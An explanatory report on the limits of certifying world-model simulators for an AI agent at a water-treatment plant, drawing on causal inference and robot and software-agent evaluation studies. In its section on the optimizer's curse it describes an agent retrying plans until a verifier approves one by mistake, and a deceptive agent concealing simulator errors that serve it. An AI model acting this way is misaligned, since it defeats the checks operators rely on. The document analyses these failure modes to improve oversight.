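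Something similar could happen at the plant. Suppose the simulator has learned from years of records that when a dose is wrong, somebody corrects it within the hour. That was true because the operators kept an eye on the gauges. After a few months with a reliable agent in charge, they check less often. The simulator still predicts a correction within the hour, and the verifier approves riskier doses on the strength of it. These conditions are well inside the validation domain as the engineers measured it, since they have plenty of data on wrong doses. They have none on operators who have stopped looking. (Whether records of what people chose to do can ever predict the effects of doing something else is a wider question about cause and effect, and further trouble arises if people react to the simulator's own predictions.)

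Lucas thought economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy that follows a fixed rule everyone understands, but that no model, present or future, could forecast the results of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. An open-ended agent that makes up its plans as it goes along is close to the second case.

### Does the agent have to be dishonest?

None of these arguments depends on the agent's motives. An agent that wants the water to be safe can still propose unforeseen plans or prefer the bypass, and the operators will be at least as relaxed around a trustworthy agent as around a devious one.

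The optimizer's curse doesn't need a motive either, but it does need some process that selects plans by their scores in the simulator. The controller that put out the fireballs was a set of 1,088 numbers that an evolutionary procedure adjusted to raise its score. It had no knowledge that it was in a simulation and no intention to deceive. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the danger as arising "endogenously from the optimizer itself" as well as from adversaries.

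At the plant, the selection could happen innocently in several ways. The agent might use the simulator to choose among its ideas before submitting one. Its developers might have trained it on which plans the verifier approved. It might also try something else after each refusal. In the example with 1,000 equally risky plans, an agent that submitted them in random order would need about 44 attempts on average to get one approved by mistake.

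Dishonesty would make matters worse. A deceptive agent could look for errors that serve its own purposes and conceal them. An honest one could tell the engineers that the plan that passed was its forty-fourth, so they could give the verdict less weight. The engineers could also require the agent to submit a single plan, chosen without regard to the simulator, and to accept a refusal as final. That would remove most of the optimizer's curse, but the agent might still propose the bypass, and it would get little done if the verifier often refused.

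## Can a model checked on observations predict actions never taken?

Even if the agent at the water-treatment plant is honest, the engineers may have the wrong kind of evidence about its plans. Their logs record what happened after operators chose a dose, but the verifier needs to predict what will happen if the agent sets one. The operators' reasons for choosing a dose may also affect the quality of the treated water.

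The engineers who tested the blood pump largely avoided this problem. They set the flow and speed themselves, so nothing about the blood influenced which conditions they tested. A simulator checked only against records of ordinary operation can match them perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of the agent's actions.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, associate with seeing, doing and imagining. At the plant, the questions might be:

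- Seeing: in the hours when the dose was high, how often did the water break a limit?
- Doing: if somebody sets the dose high, how often will the water break the limit?
- Imagining: today the dose was high and the water broke the limit. Would it have done so at a low dose?

An *interventional question* is about what would happen if someone took an action. Every query to the world model is interventional because it is about what would happen if the agent carried out a plan.

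Pearl defines the levels precisely with a *structural causal model*. The model has background variables, which vary at random, and an equation that computes each other variable from the background variables and the rest of the model. Running the equations unchanged gives the probabilities for seeing. For doing, one replaces only the equation for the dose, fixing the dose at "high", which Pearl writes as do(dose = high). For imagining, one runs the original and altered equations with the same background values and compares the results.

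Patients who take a drug can survive more often than those who don't, even if giving it to everyone would cause more deaths than giving it to no one. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But only 25 percent would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to no one. This happens because some people have a natural resistance to the disease, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that only resistant people get. The drug helps those patients, but everyone without the resistance dies if they take it.

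### Two models that fit the same records

Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of them harmful, so the plant must also keep them below a limit. Suppose operators use a high dose exactly when the inlet water is dirty, which is half the time. The water breaches the by-product limit in 10 percent of high-dose hours and 2 percent of low-dose hours. The agent proposes to use the high dose all the time.

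The engineers have two candidate simulators. In one, only dirt affects breaches, so a constant high dose leaves the overall breach rate at 6 percent, the average of 10 percent in the half of the hours with dirty water and 2 percent in the half with clean water. In the other, only the dose affects breaches, so a constant high dose gives a breach rate of 10 percent.

| | High dose, dirty water (in the records) | Low dose, clean water (in the records) | High dose all the time (predicted) |
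|---|---|---|---|
| Only dirt matters | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Only dose matters | 10% | 2% | 10% |

If the safety specification allows breaches 8 percent of the time, the verifier will approve the plan with one simulator and block it with the other. Ten more years of the same kind of records wouldn't help anyone choose between the simulators, because both make the same predictions for every hour in the log.

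Dirt is a possible *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. An engineer who ignored it would read the effect of each dose straight from the log. If only dirt matters, she would predict that always using the low dose leads to breaches 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 6 percent. If the specification allowed breaches only 4 percent of the time, the verifier would approve a plan that it should block. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a general version of this result for a simple class of models with a hidden confounder. Even the best possible predictor of the records has a definite error when someone intervenes, and more records of the same kind don't reduce it. In a system with several parts, the error can also grow, shrink or cancel as it passes from one part to the next.

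### What "almost always" means

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the plant's situation is the normal one. They say that a higher level of the causal hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one if the facts at the lower level settle every question at the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that this almost never happens.

"Almost" here means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that any of its levels collapses is zero. Models with a collapsed level still exist. For instance, if one variable is a coin flip and the other copies it, facts about seeing and doing determine everything about imagining.

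The qualification matters only for the step from doing to imagining. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every structural causal model there is another that produces identical observations but has different effects under some intervention. Even a complete lack of correlation doesn't by itself show that an action has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe records in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent and half of all patients recover. The treatment does nothing in one model that fits those records, while in another, giving it to everyone would raise recovery to 75 percent.

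The theorem assumes finitely many variables with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. (A dose that depends on earlier chlorine readings creates no loop if the modeller treats each hour's dose as a separate variable.) It still allows many causal questions to be answered, and the paper warns against reading it as a general impossibility result. The theorem compares the true model with every other model that fits the data, including ones a chemist would immediately dismiss. What the engineers can conclude therefore depends on what they know besides the records.

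For most certificates, the engineers need only the level of doing, but the wording of a safety specification can require more. Suppose an experiment showed that a plan of constant high doses leads to breaches 6 percent of the time, the same as the operators' routine. The two are then equivalent under a specification that limits the breach rate. But if the specification forbids *causing* a breach in an hour that would otherwise have been fine, the engineers need the level of imagining. The plan differs from the routine only when the water is clean, and both then have a 2 percent breach rate. The plan causes no breaches if those breaches come in the same hours under both, but if they come in different hours, it causes one in 1 percent of all hours.

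*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reports that models of patients can agree on the risk under each treatment but disagree on the fraction of patients whom switching treatments would harm.

### How much the records do settle

Records still rule out some answers. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) shows how much one can conclude about a treatment without assuming anything about why people received it. The same reasoning applies directly to the dose.

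In half the hours, the dose was high anyway, and the log shows a breach rate of 10 percent. In the other half, the dose was low. Let q be the share of those low-dose hours in which a high dose would have led to a breach. Then:

P(breach | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × q

The log contains no information about q, because nobody used a high dose in those hours. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the breach rate under a constant high dose is between 5 and 55 percent.

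Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data can narrow it to a range but not to a single number. This uncertainty differs from the kind that comes from a small sample. With more records, the engineers would know the figures of 5 and 55 percent more precisely, but the gap between them would stay the same.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that the width of the range, as a share of all conceivable values, is 1 minus the probability that people took the action anyway. It also proves that the range can't be narrowed without further assumptions. For an action that nobody has taken, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent. It is nearly as wide for long plans. If dirt comes and goes independently from hour to hour, operators use the high dose throughout only about one ten-hour stretch in a thousand. For a plan to use the high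 dose for all ten hours, the range for a breach in the tenth hour therefore covers 99.9 of the 100 percentage points.

Partial knowledge of how people chose their actions can narrow the range of possible effects. In 1997, Alexander Balke and Pearl derived bounds on a treatment's effect in trials where researchers assign it at random but some participants don't comply. A plant would resemble such a trial if a computer recommended doses at random and operators sometimes overrode it.

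### Refuting a simulator without certifying it

Even bounds this wide can rule out a bad simulator. One that predicts a 3 percent breach rate for a constant high dose must be wrong, whatever the operators' reasons were. The two that predict 6 and 10 percent are both consistent with the bounds.

Cornish and colleagues apply this idea to digital twins. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if it gives the true probabilities of outcomes for almost every starting state and every sequence of actions. Observational records alone, however many, can't certify that a twin has this property, but they can show that it lacks it. The paper mentions V&V 40, the engineering standard for medical simulations, among the guidelines that still leave a gap between general advice and a rigorous, practical method.

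To try out their method, they compared the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, with records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used 5 percent of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses that would have to be true if Pulse were correct, and tested these on the rest. They rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of the 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently put chloride too low and sodium too high. Much of the method's ability to detect these errors came from tighter bounds that take account of each patient's condition during treatment. With Manski's original bounds, they rejected only one of 46 hypotheses about chloride and nine of 46 about sodium.

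They also compared the simulator's output directly with the records, which is how people usually validate a model. In one pair of comparisons, for bicarbonate in the blood, the bounds proved that the output closer to the records was wrong, while the other might have been right. Closeness to observational records is thus an unreliable guide to accuracy about actions, in practice as well as in theory.

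Passing such a test is weak support for a certificate, though, because both of the plant's simulators would pass it. The engineers need an experiment or an assumption to choose between them.

### Trying the action

The most direct remedy is to use the high dose when the water is clean and see what happens. If a coin toss decides the dose, the choice can't depend on the water. In clean hours with a high dose, one simulator predicts a 2 percent breach rate and the other 10 percent. Over a hundred such hours, that is about two breaches versus about ten, which is usually enough to tell which simulator is right.

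An experiment's results apply to later use only if conditions stay much the same, and somebody has to accept the consequences of running it. A few by-product breaches may be tolerable, but the plans where a wrong answer matters most are usually too dangerous to try.

Yu (2026) gives an extreme example of how much an experiment can add to observation in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. In his family of two-action environments, a learner with unlimited observational records must do worse than the best policy in at least one environment, but a single informative trial can be enough to choose perfectly in all of them. The plant would require more trials because its breaches are partly random.

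Full randomisation may not be necessary. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), the agents that supplied the training data varied their actions at random to different degrees. More random variation reduced the world model's error under new policies, by a factor of up to a hundred when those policies were adversarial. Across 1,240 trained models, those that recovered the causal structure better also predicted better, but only because more random variation improved both. At the plant, small random changes to the dose might similarly help more than a cleverer analysis of the old logs.

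A simulator makes experiments easy, because one can save its state and run it forward twice with different actions. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trains a world model on the differences between such paired runs. In one test, the model's error in predicting the effects of actions was 28 percent lower than that of a model trained on the same runs without the pairing. But the model learns the effects of actions in the simulator, so if the plant's simulator wrongly omits the effect of the dose, a world model trained on it will too.

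### Adjusting for the dirt

If the engineers cannot run an experiment, they can try to separate the effect of dirt on breaches from that of dose. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here dirt has arrows to dose and breaches, and dose may also have an arrow to breaches.

Dose and breaches are then connected in two ways. One is the effect the engineers want to know. The other runs backwards from dose to dirt and then forwards to breaches, and is called a *back-door path* because it enters the dose through an incoming arrow. Comparing only hours with equally dirty water blocks this path. The engineers can then average over how often the water is dirty or clean:

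P(breach | do(high)) = P(breach | high, dirty) × P(dirty) + P(breach | high, clean) × P(clean)

This is the *back-door adjustment*. It fails in the example even if the log records the dirt perfectly, because the log has no clean hours with a high dose from which to calculate P(breach | high, clean).

The data lack *overlap*, which requires that people have sometimes taken the proposed action in the situations where the agent might take it. Suppose instead that operators also used a high dose in one clean hour in ten, for reasons unrelated to the water, and that the breach rate in those hours was 3 percent. The adjustment would give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3, or 6.5 percent. If they had used a high dose in only one clean hour in ten thousand, the formula would still work in principle, but the estimate would depend on very few hours.

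The adjustment also assumes the graph is right, and the riskiest assumptions are the arrows it leaves out. Perhaps operators also choose a high dose when they smell algae, and algae lead to more by-products. If nobody records the smell, adjusting for dirt leaves some of the bias. *Medical world models in healthcare* makes the same point about treatment, noting that adjusting for measured confounders does not eliminate unmeasured ones.

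Developers who train a world model on logs need to make these assumptions too. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats it as an open research question whether such models learn how the world responds to interventions or only what plausibly comes next. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, set out conditions under which the two come to the same thing for a single step:

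- The outcome in the log is the one that the recorded action would produce if somebody took it deliberately.
- Setting the action changes nothing else about how the system works.
- Whoever chose the logged actions used no information about the outcome that the log omits.
- The log contains the action in question in the relevant circumstances.

The model's data don't have to include everything that affects the outcome. Unrecorded wear in a pump makes predictions less certain, but it causes confounding only if it also influenced someone's choice of dose.

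An AI agent's logs can meet one of these conditions better than human operators' logs do. Developers can record everything the agent uses to make its choices, which rules out a hidden reason like the smell of algae. But the agent's logs may meet another condition less well, because if the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances, the log contains no evidence about the alternatives. The requirement that nothing else changes can also fail, for example if operators stop watching the gauges once the agent is in charge.

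### What chemistry adds

Engineers usually know something about how their plant works, and even rough knowledge can help a lot. Suppose they assume that a higher dose never makes a breach less likely when the water is equally dirty. A high dose in the clean hours would then lead to breaches at least 2 percent of the time, the logged rate for a low dose in those hours. If they also assume that cleaner water never makes a breach more likely at the same dose, the breach rate for a high dose in the clean hours is at most 10 percent, the rate for a high dose in dirty water.

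So q lies between 0.02 and 0.10, and the range for a constant high dose shrinks from 5–55 percent to 6–10 percent. The two simulators' predictions are now the ends of the range. The engineers narrowed it with two assumptions about direction and no new data. The assumptions are plausible, but a chemist would want to check whether clean hours differ from dirty ones in other ways, such as temperature.

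*Medical world models in healthcare* describes a similar benefit in intensive-care models. Building in whether each drug raises or lowers a quantity made the models more accurate on unfamiliar data, and reversing those directions made them less accurate.

If the engineers knew the full mechanism, they could calculate the effect of any dose directly. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and molecular biology as fields where this may be feasible. But the engineers would have to apply the relevant laws to the plant as it really is, including every length of pipe. Cornish and colleagues prove that confounding is impossible if the recorded past and the action together completely determine each new observation, as they may in some engineering systems.

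### Borrowing another plant's experiment

Someone may already have run the experiment in another town. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines *transportability* as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experimental study to a new population where only observational studies are possible.

Suppose the other town randomised its doses and found that a high dose led to breaches 10 percent of the time in dirty water and 3 percent in clean water. Its water is dirty a fifth of the time, so its overall breach rate at a high dose is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.4 percent. That figure doesn't apply to the first plant, where the water is dirty half the time. The first plant's rate would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3, or 6.5 percent.

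This calculation assumes that the towns differ in how often the water is dirty, but not in how dirty or clean water responds to chlorine. Engineers can express such assumptions in a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. A known procedure uses the diagram to determine whether the result can be transferred and, according to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), produces the right formula whenever one exists. If the other town's river carries a different kind of organic matter, the engineers have to mark the variable for breaches as well, and the simple reweighting is no longer valid.

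Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to announce threats to their conclusions publicly but keep their assumptions private, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. A certificate for the simulator should state its assumptions explicitly. A laboratory can test the assumption that "dirty water here responds to chlorine as it does in the other town", whereas a general warning that "results may not apply to other plants" gives a verifier nothing to check.

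### A known dial and an unknown chemical

An action can be new to the plant in two ways. The agent may set a familiar variable for a new reason, as when it uses a high dose in clean water. Or it may do something that no variable in the model represents, such as adding a chemical the modellers never considered.

With a familiar variable, the question is at least well defined. The engineers can write do(dose = high), but they may lack the evidence to answer it. They need to check overlap to know which parts of the answer come from data. They could easily miss a lack of overlap if they described the validation domain as a list of ranges. The simulator's tests covered doses from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre and both clean and dirty water. A high dose in clean water is inside both ranges, but nobody has observed it.

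Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, study this gap in learned world models, which often fail on new combinations of familiar situations and actions. They explain how the gap can arise. If a situation always comes with the same action in the training data, a model can predict what comes next from the situation alone and ignore the action. The simulator in which only dirt matters does precisely this. (Some theorems imply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned causal models, but they don't show that anyone can read those causes from a log like the plant's.)

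However, overlap doesn't have to extend to every combination of variables. Nam and colleagues point out that each part of a system may depend on only a few of them. If chlorine decay depends on temperature and dirt but not on the pump schedule, the engineers can predict decay under an untried schedule, provided the tests covered that combination of temperature and dirt. The engineers must also be right about what decay depends on.

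An agent can also set a familiar variable in an unfamiliar way. It might reach a daily average of 3 milligrams per litre with a few large bursts, while operators always dosed steadily. Pearl and Bareinboim treat predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another as a special case of transport. The engineers would need either a reason to think that the difference between bursts and steady dosing doesn't matter or a model that represents it.

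The causal formulas can't be applied to a chemical the model doesn't represent, because intervening means replacing a variable's equation and the chemical has no variable. The engineers could add one, but the records contain no hours in which the chemical was switched on, so the assumption-free range for its effects would run from 0 to 100 percent. Adjustment would not narrow that range, and a graph would help only if somebody already knew where to draw the new arrows.

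Sometimes engineers can translate an unfamiliar action into familiar terms. If the chemical matters only because it makes the water more alkaline, and the simulator represents alkalinity correctly, then adding the chemical amounts to setting a known variable in a new way. This translation fails if the chemical has other effects that matter, such as reacting with chlorine or corroding a pipe. Plant records from before anyone used the chemical can't rule out such effects, but laboratory tests might.

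Whether the causal model can express new control software depends on what the software changes. If it only chooses the dose by a different rule, the engineers can replace the old rule in the model with the new one. If it also changes which sensors the pumps respond to, it may create connections that the graph doesn't contain. An open-ended agent can propose either kind of change, or both in one plan, so somebody has to notice which parts the model can express. Otherwise the verifier may drop the new chemical from the query, and the simulator will return a probability for the plan without it.

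## How do learned world models fare on unfamiliar plans?

The engineers can at least read the equations of the plant's simulator to find out whether a plan involves something it has no variable for. A neural network trained on the plant's logs would have no such list of variables to check. It would return a prediction for almost any plan, and the engineers would need experiments to learn which predictions to trust. Researchers have run such experiments on models of streets, planets, robots and computers.

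### Taxi routes with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks.

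On new trips, about 99 percent of the routes from both networks followed real streets all the way, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. Replacing 1 percent of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent, and replacing 10 percent cut it to 8 percent. The random-walk network's share was still 97 percent when half of its turns were replaced.

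The shortest-route network's success on ordinary trips was therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in places an efficient driver never reaches. A log kept by competent plant operators has a similar gap, because it contains few bad decisions and so little information about what happens after one.

Vafa and colleagues thought the networks had learned incoherent maps. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that network and found a highly faithful map. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity to encode a different intersection, the next turn usually changed to match.

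They concluded that the network sometimes failed to track its position on the map, especially when it had made many turns and was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of its training data but 5.4 percent of the test that had produced the strange map.

The network completed only 63 percent of trips when the researchers repeatedly forced the legal turn it rated least likely, even though an inspector who had found the accurate map might reasonably have approved it. Smaller networks with comparable maps completed about 78 percent. Inspection was more useful for the shortest-route network, where the same methods could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections. So looking inside a world model can reveal that it is bad, but a model that passes inspection still needs to be tested in the situations it will face.

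### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems learned to predict the positions of planets. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. When they repeated this with many solar systems and looked for the formula that best described the model's predictions, they got a different formula for each sample, and never Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

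The experiment didn't test whether the network could predict where a planet would go if something pushed it off course, so it doesn't show that the network would get this wrong. But it does weaken one argument for certifying a world model broadly, that such accurate predictions must come from the underlying laws and will therefore extend to other questions. Parker's warning against taking success at one task as support for "the model" as a whole applies here too.

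### Ranking robots and predicting their success

Testing robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Developers therefore want to test a robot's control policy inside a video world model, which starts from an image of the scene and generates what the robot's cameras would see as the robot moves.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a learned world model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In ordinary scenes, the model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

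A model can be adequate for ranking policies without being adequate for checking whether a plan's risk is below a limit. A model that halves every success rate still ranks all the policies correctly, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the true rates. That is enough for a developer choosing the best version, but a verifier has to compare the predicted risk with a limit. If two plans have true risks of 3 and 6 percent and the model predicts 0.5 and 1 percent, it ranks them correctly, but a verifier with a 2 percent limit will approve both.

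A world model that underestimates one policy's success does not necessarily err on the side of caution with others. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that the direction of the error can change with the policy. They trained their world model partly on runs by one robot policy, then tested it on that policy and on versions with random noise added to the robot's movements. They used a conventional simulator to measure the true success rates.

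| Policy | True success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, by set of tasks | 47–91% | 16–69% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated how well the familiar policy did on all four sets of tasks and overestimated every noisy policy. A language model judged from the videos whether the robot had succeeded. It had rarely mistaken a failure for a success in a separate check, so the false successes probably came from the world model.

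Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the world model ranked the noisy policies in the right order. But the original policy succeeded about 67 percent of the time on average across the four sets of tasks, and the model predicted only about 42 percent. It ranked this policy slightly below one that almost always fails. The predicted gap between the two is within the margin of error, but the true gap is very large, and a model that is useful for ranking should detect it.

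*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues), a later version of this work, reports that policies' success rates in the world model correlate highly with their success rates on real robots, and that the world model preserves rankings across policy versions and sizes. This is good evidence that it can rank policies like the ones tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states.

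### Where the models generalised well

The Google DeepMind model handled some unfamiliar scenes well. The researchers changed the background, added soft toys as distractions, or told the robot to handle objects absent from its training data. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted which changes would hurt performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, although the predicted rates were too low. Comparing policies was harder on unfamiliar objects because all the policies did badly.

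Predictions of absolute success rates have also improved. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on modelling failures as well as successes, reports that its predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The predicted ranking of policies was also almost perfect, with one tie between two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

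Other models still overestimate how often robots succeed. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models made tasks look easier than they were on real robots, even though one ranked the policies better. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies a common error, in which the robot fails to grasp an object but the generated video shows it completing the task. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.92 to 7.08 points.

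Variety in the training data probably explains a good part of the better results. The taxi network that coped with detours had learned from random walks, which include many turns that no efficient driver would make. *MLE-World* (2026) makes a similar point about a language model that predicts a machine-learning program's output before anyone runs it. Such a model, if trained only on clean runs, is least accurate on programs with bugs, where its predictions are most needed, so the developers kept failed runs in the data.

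Records of failures and unusual doses could help the plant's engineers in the same way, but not with plans nobody has thought of yet.

### Who chooses the actions?

Some of these tests are closer to the verifier's situation than others. *OSCAR* (2026) replays movements recorded from seven robot policies and has its world model generate what the cameras would have seen. This tests whether the model predicts the results of a fixed list of actions. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) uses a similar test and states that the test does not show what happens when a policy responds to the generated images.

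In a *closed-loop* test, the policy receives a generated image and outputs a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. An early error can then lead the policy somewhere it would not have gone in reality. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that the same policy can therefore take different actions in different world models. The tests by Google DeepMind and Quevedo's group were closed-loop.

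The quality of the world model matters a great deal in such tests. *BWM* (2026) reports that, across six models tested in closed loop with the same five policies, the correlation between predicted and true success ranged from 0.483 to 0.986. Even the highest figure needs some caution, because there were only five policies and they were chosen to differ in ability, which makes them easier to tell apart than policies of nearly equal skill.

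Ma and colleagues studied a much larger set of 324,000 generated video segments, chained together into closed-loop episodes. They found that a world model's reliability as an evaluator depended more on following the robot's actions faithfully over a long episode than on looking realistic in the short term. An engineer who judged a world model by a few convincing clips could easily choose the wrong one.

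Closed-loop tests still give the agent limited freedom. The robots had fixed tasks, and the policies did not search for movements that would score well in the world model being tested. High correlations in these tests are therefore weak evidence about an agent that does search, like the humanoid robot that learned to make a box jump into its grasp.

### Screening an agent's actions on a computer

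Safety checks for software agents are closer to the verifier. A language model predicts the result of a proposed action, and a guard can block the action if the prediction looks dangerous. *SafePred* (2026) reports that this made an agent safer on OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate computers. The gains were clear when strong commercial models made the predictions, but openly available models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high-risk.

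Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined such guards in more detail in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave four agents office-style computer work and household tasks in a simulator. In one condition, the agents acted without predictions. In another, a guard checked the actions the agents chose and returned any it blocked, so that the agents could revise them and try again.

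On the computer tasks, the guard raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. On the household tasks, the share of runs that succeeded and were confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 percent for one agent but fell for the other three, only slightly in one case. The guard also made the models process about six times as much text on the computer tasks and about three times as much on the household tasks.

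The researchers separately tested seven prediction models on recorded runs. Models with high overall accuracy often missed many risks. For example, if 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that calls every action safe is 95 percent accurate but misses all five. The share of risky actions that a model catches is therefore more informative for a verifier than overall accuracy.

Several models also caught noticeably fewer risks when the risks were further ahead. But to predict a later risk, they had to guess both what the agent would do next and what would result. A verifier that receives the whole plan at the start doesn't have to guess the agent's actions, so this finding may overstate how often it would miss later risks.

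Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the guard's predictions for one agent. With normal predictions, the agent's safety score was 85.1. Replacing the predictions' content with irrelevant material raised the score to 88.6, and inverting the predictions raised it to 90.1. But inverting them also cut the task completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has fewer chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score doesn't by itself show that the predictions are good.

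In another condition, the researchers ran each proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment where it could do no harm, and gave the guard the observed result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Checking one action at a time still left violations later in the run, so a more accurate model of the next step would probably not have been enough to prevent them for this agent.

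### Harms too rare to count

Most of these experiments measured task success or fairly common rule violations. None shows that a world model can predict how often a rare harm will occur.

The Google DeepMind team used its model to look for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes that contained hazards and watching what the robot policy did. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved its gripper into contact with a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

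These tests found real problems without putting anyone at risk, which is a valuable use of a world model. They don't measure how common such problems are, and they can't reveal a danger that the model fails to generate. The laptop example also shows that a success rate is a poor substitute for a harm rate, because the robot can complete its task and cause damage with the same movement.

Checking a predicted rate of rare harms would take very many real trials. If a harm occurs once in a thousand trials, 1,600 trials will contain fewer than two cases on average. An average error of 2.41 percentage points in success rates is small enough for many comparisons between robots, but the same error in a harm rate would be more than twice a 1 percent limit.

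The plans in these tests were also short. Google DeepMind's episodes lasted eight seconds, and the team says it has yet to reach the milestone of consistent videos lasting a minute or more. At the water-treatment plant, however, a wrong dose might take hours to affect the water at the outlet.

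## Can a purpose be defined broadly enough in advance?

Nobody can list an open-ended agent's plans in advance, but a purpose doesn't have to list plans. The engineers at the water-treatment plant could try to write a purpose that covers plans they haven't thought of, in any of three ways:

- list the kinds of task the agent will do;
- fix the harmful outcome and let the agent's actions vary;
- define a class of questions mathematically, and certify the simulator for all of them.

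### Listing the kinds of task

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper on world models for robots and other physical agents, recommends that developers declare a "decision contract". The contract names the family of tasks, the class of policies, the interface through which the agent acts, how far ahead the agent plans, and the decision that the predictions will inform. At the plant, the contract might cover policies that change only the dose and the pump schedule, up to 24 hours ahead.

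This is close to the context of use in V&V 40, but it also includes the policies, which determine where a model's errors matter. The paper recommends tests with policies other than those that collected the data, ideally including policies that an optimiser found using the model. Such tests could catch exploits like the box that jumped into the robot's grasp.

The difficulty is choosing how to describe the tasks. "Run the plant efficiently" covers the new chemical, the bypass and the rewritten control software, so the engineers can infer almost nothing from it about which queries to expect. They can infer much more from "Adjust the dose", but only because it rules out most of what makes the agent open-ended. Something would also have to restrict the agent to adjusting the dose.

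The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose particular application areas for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas behind a "gatekeeper" that provides mathematical guarantees. A world model for a typical application, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or designing a clinical trial, can leave out most of the world.

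ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid for AI capabilities and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of those capabilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in her thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

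ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical processes, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. Existing projects of that kind will run to their scheduled end. The programme's main application is now cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. "Water and wastewater operations" still appears in Ammann's list of example applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

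ARIA wants a common language in which people and AI agents can model almost any kind of system, whether discrete or continuous, random or deterministic. But being able to express a model in that language is no evidence that the model is right, so engineers would still have to justify each model for its intended use.

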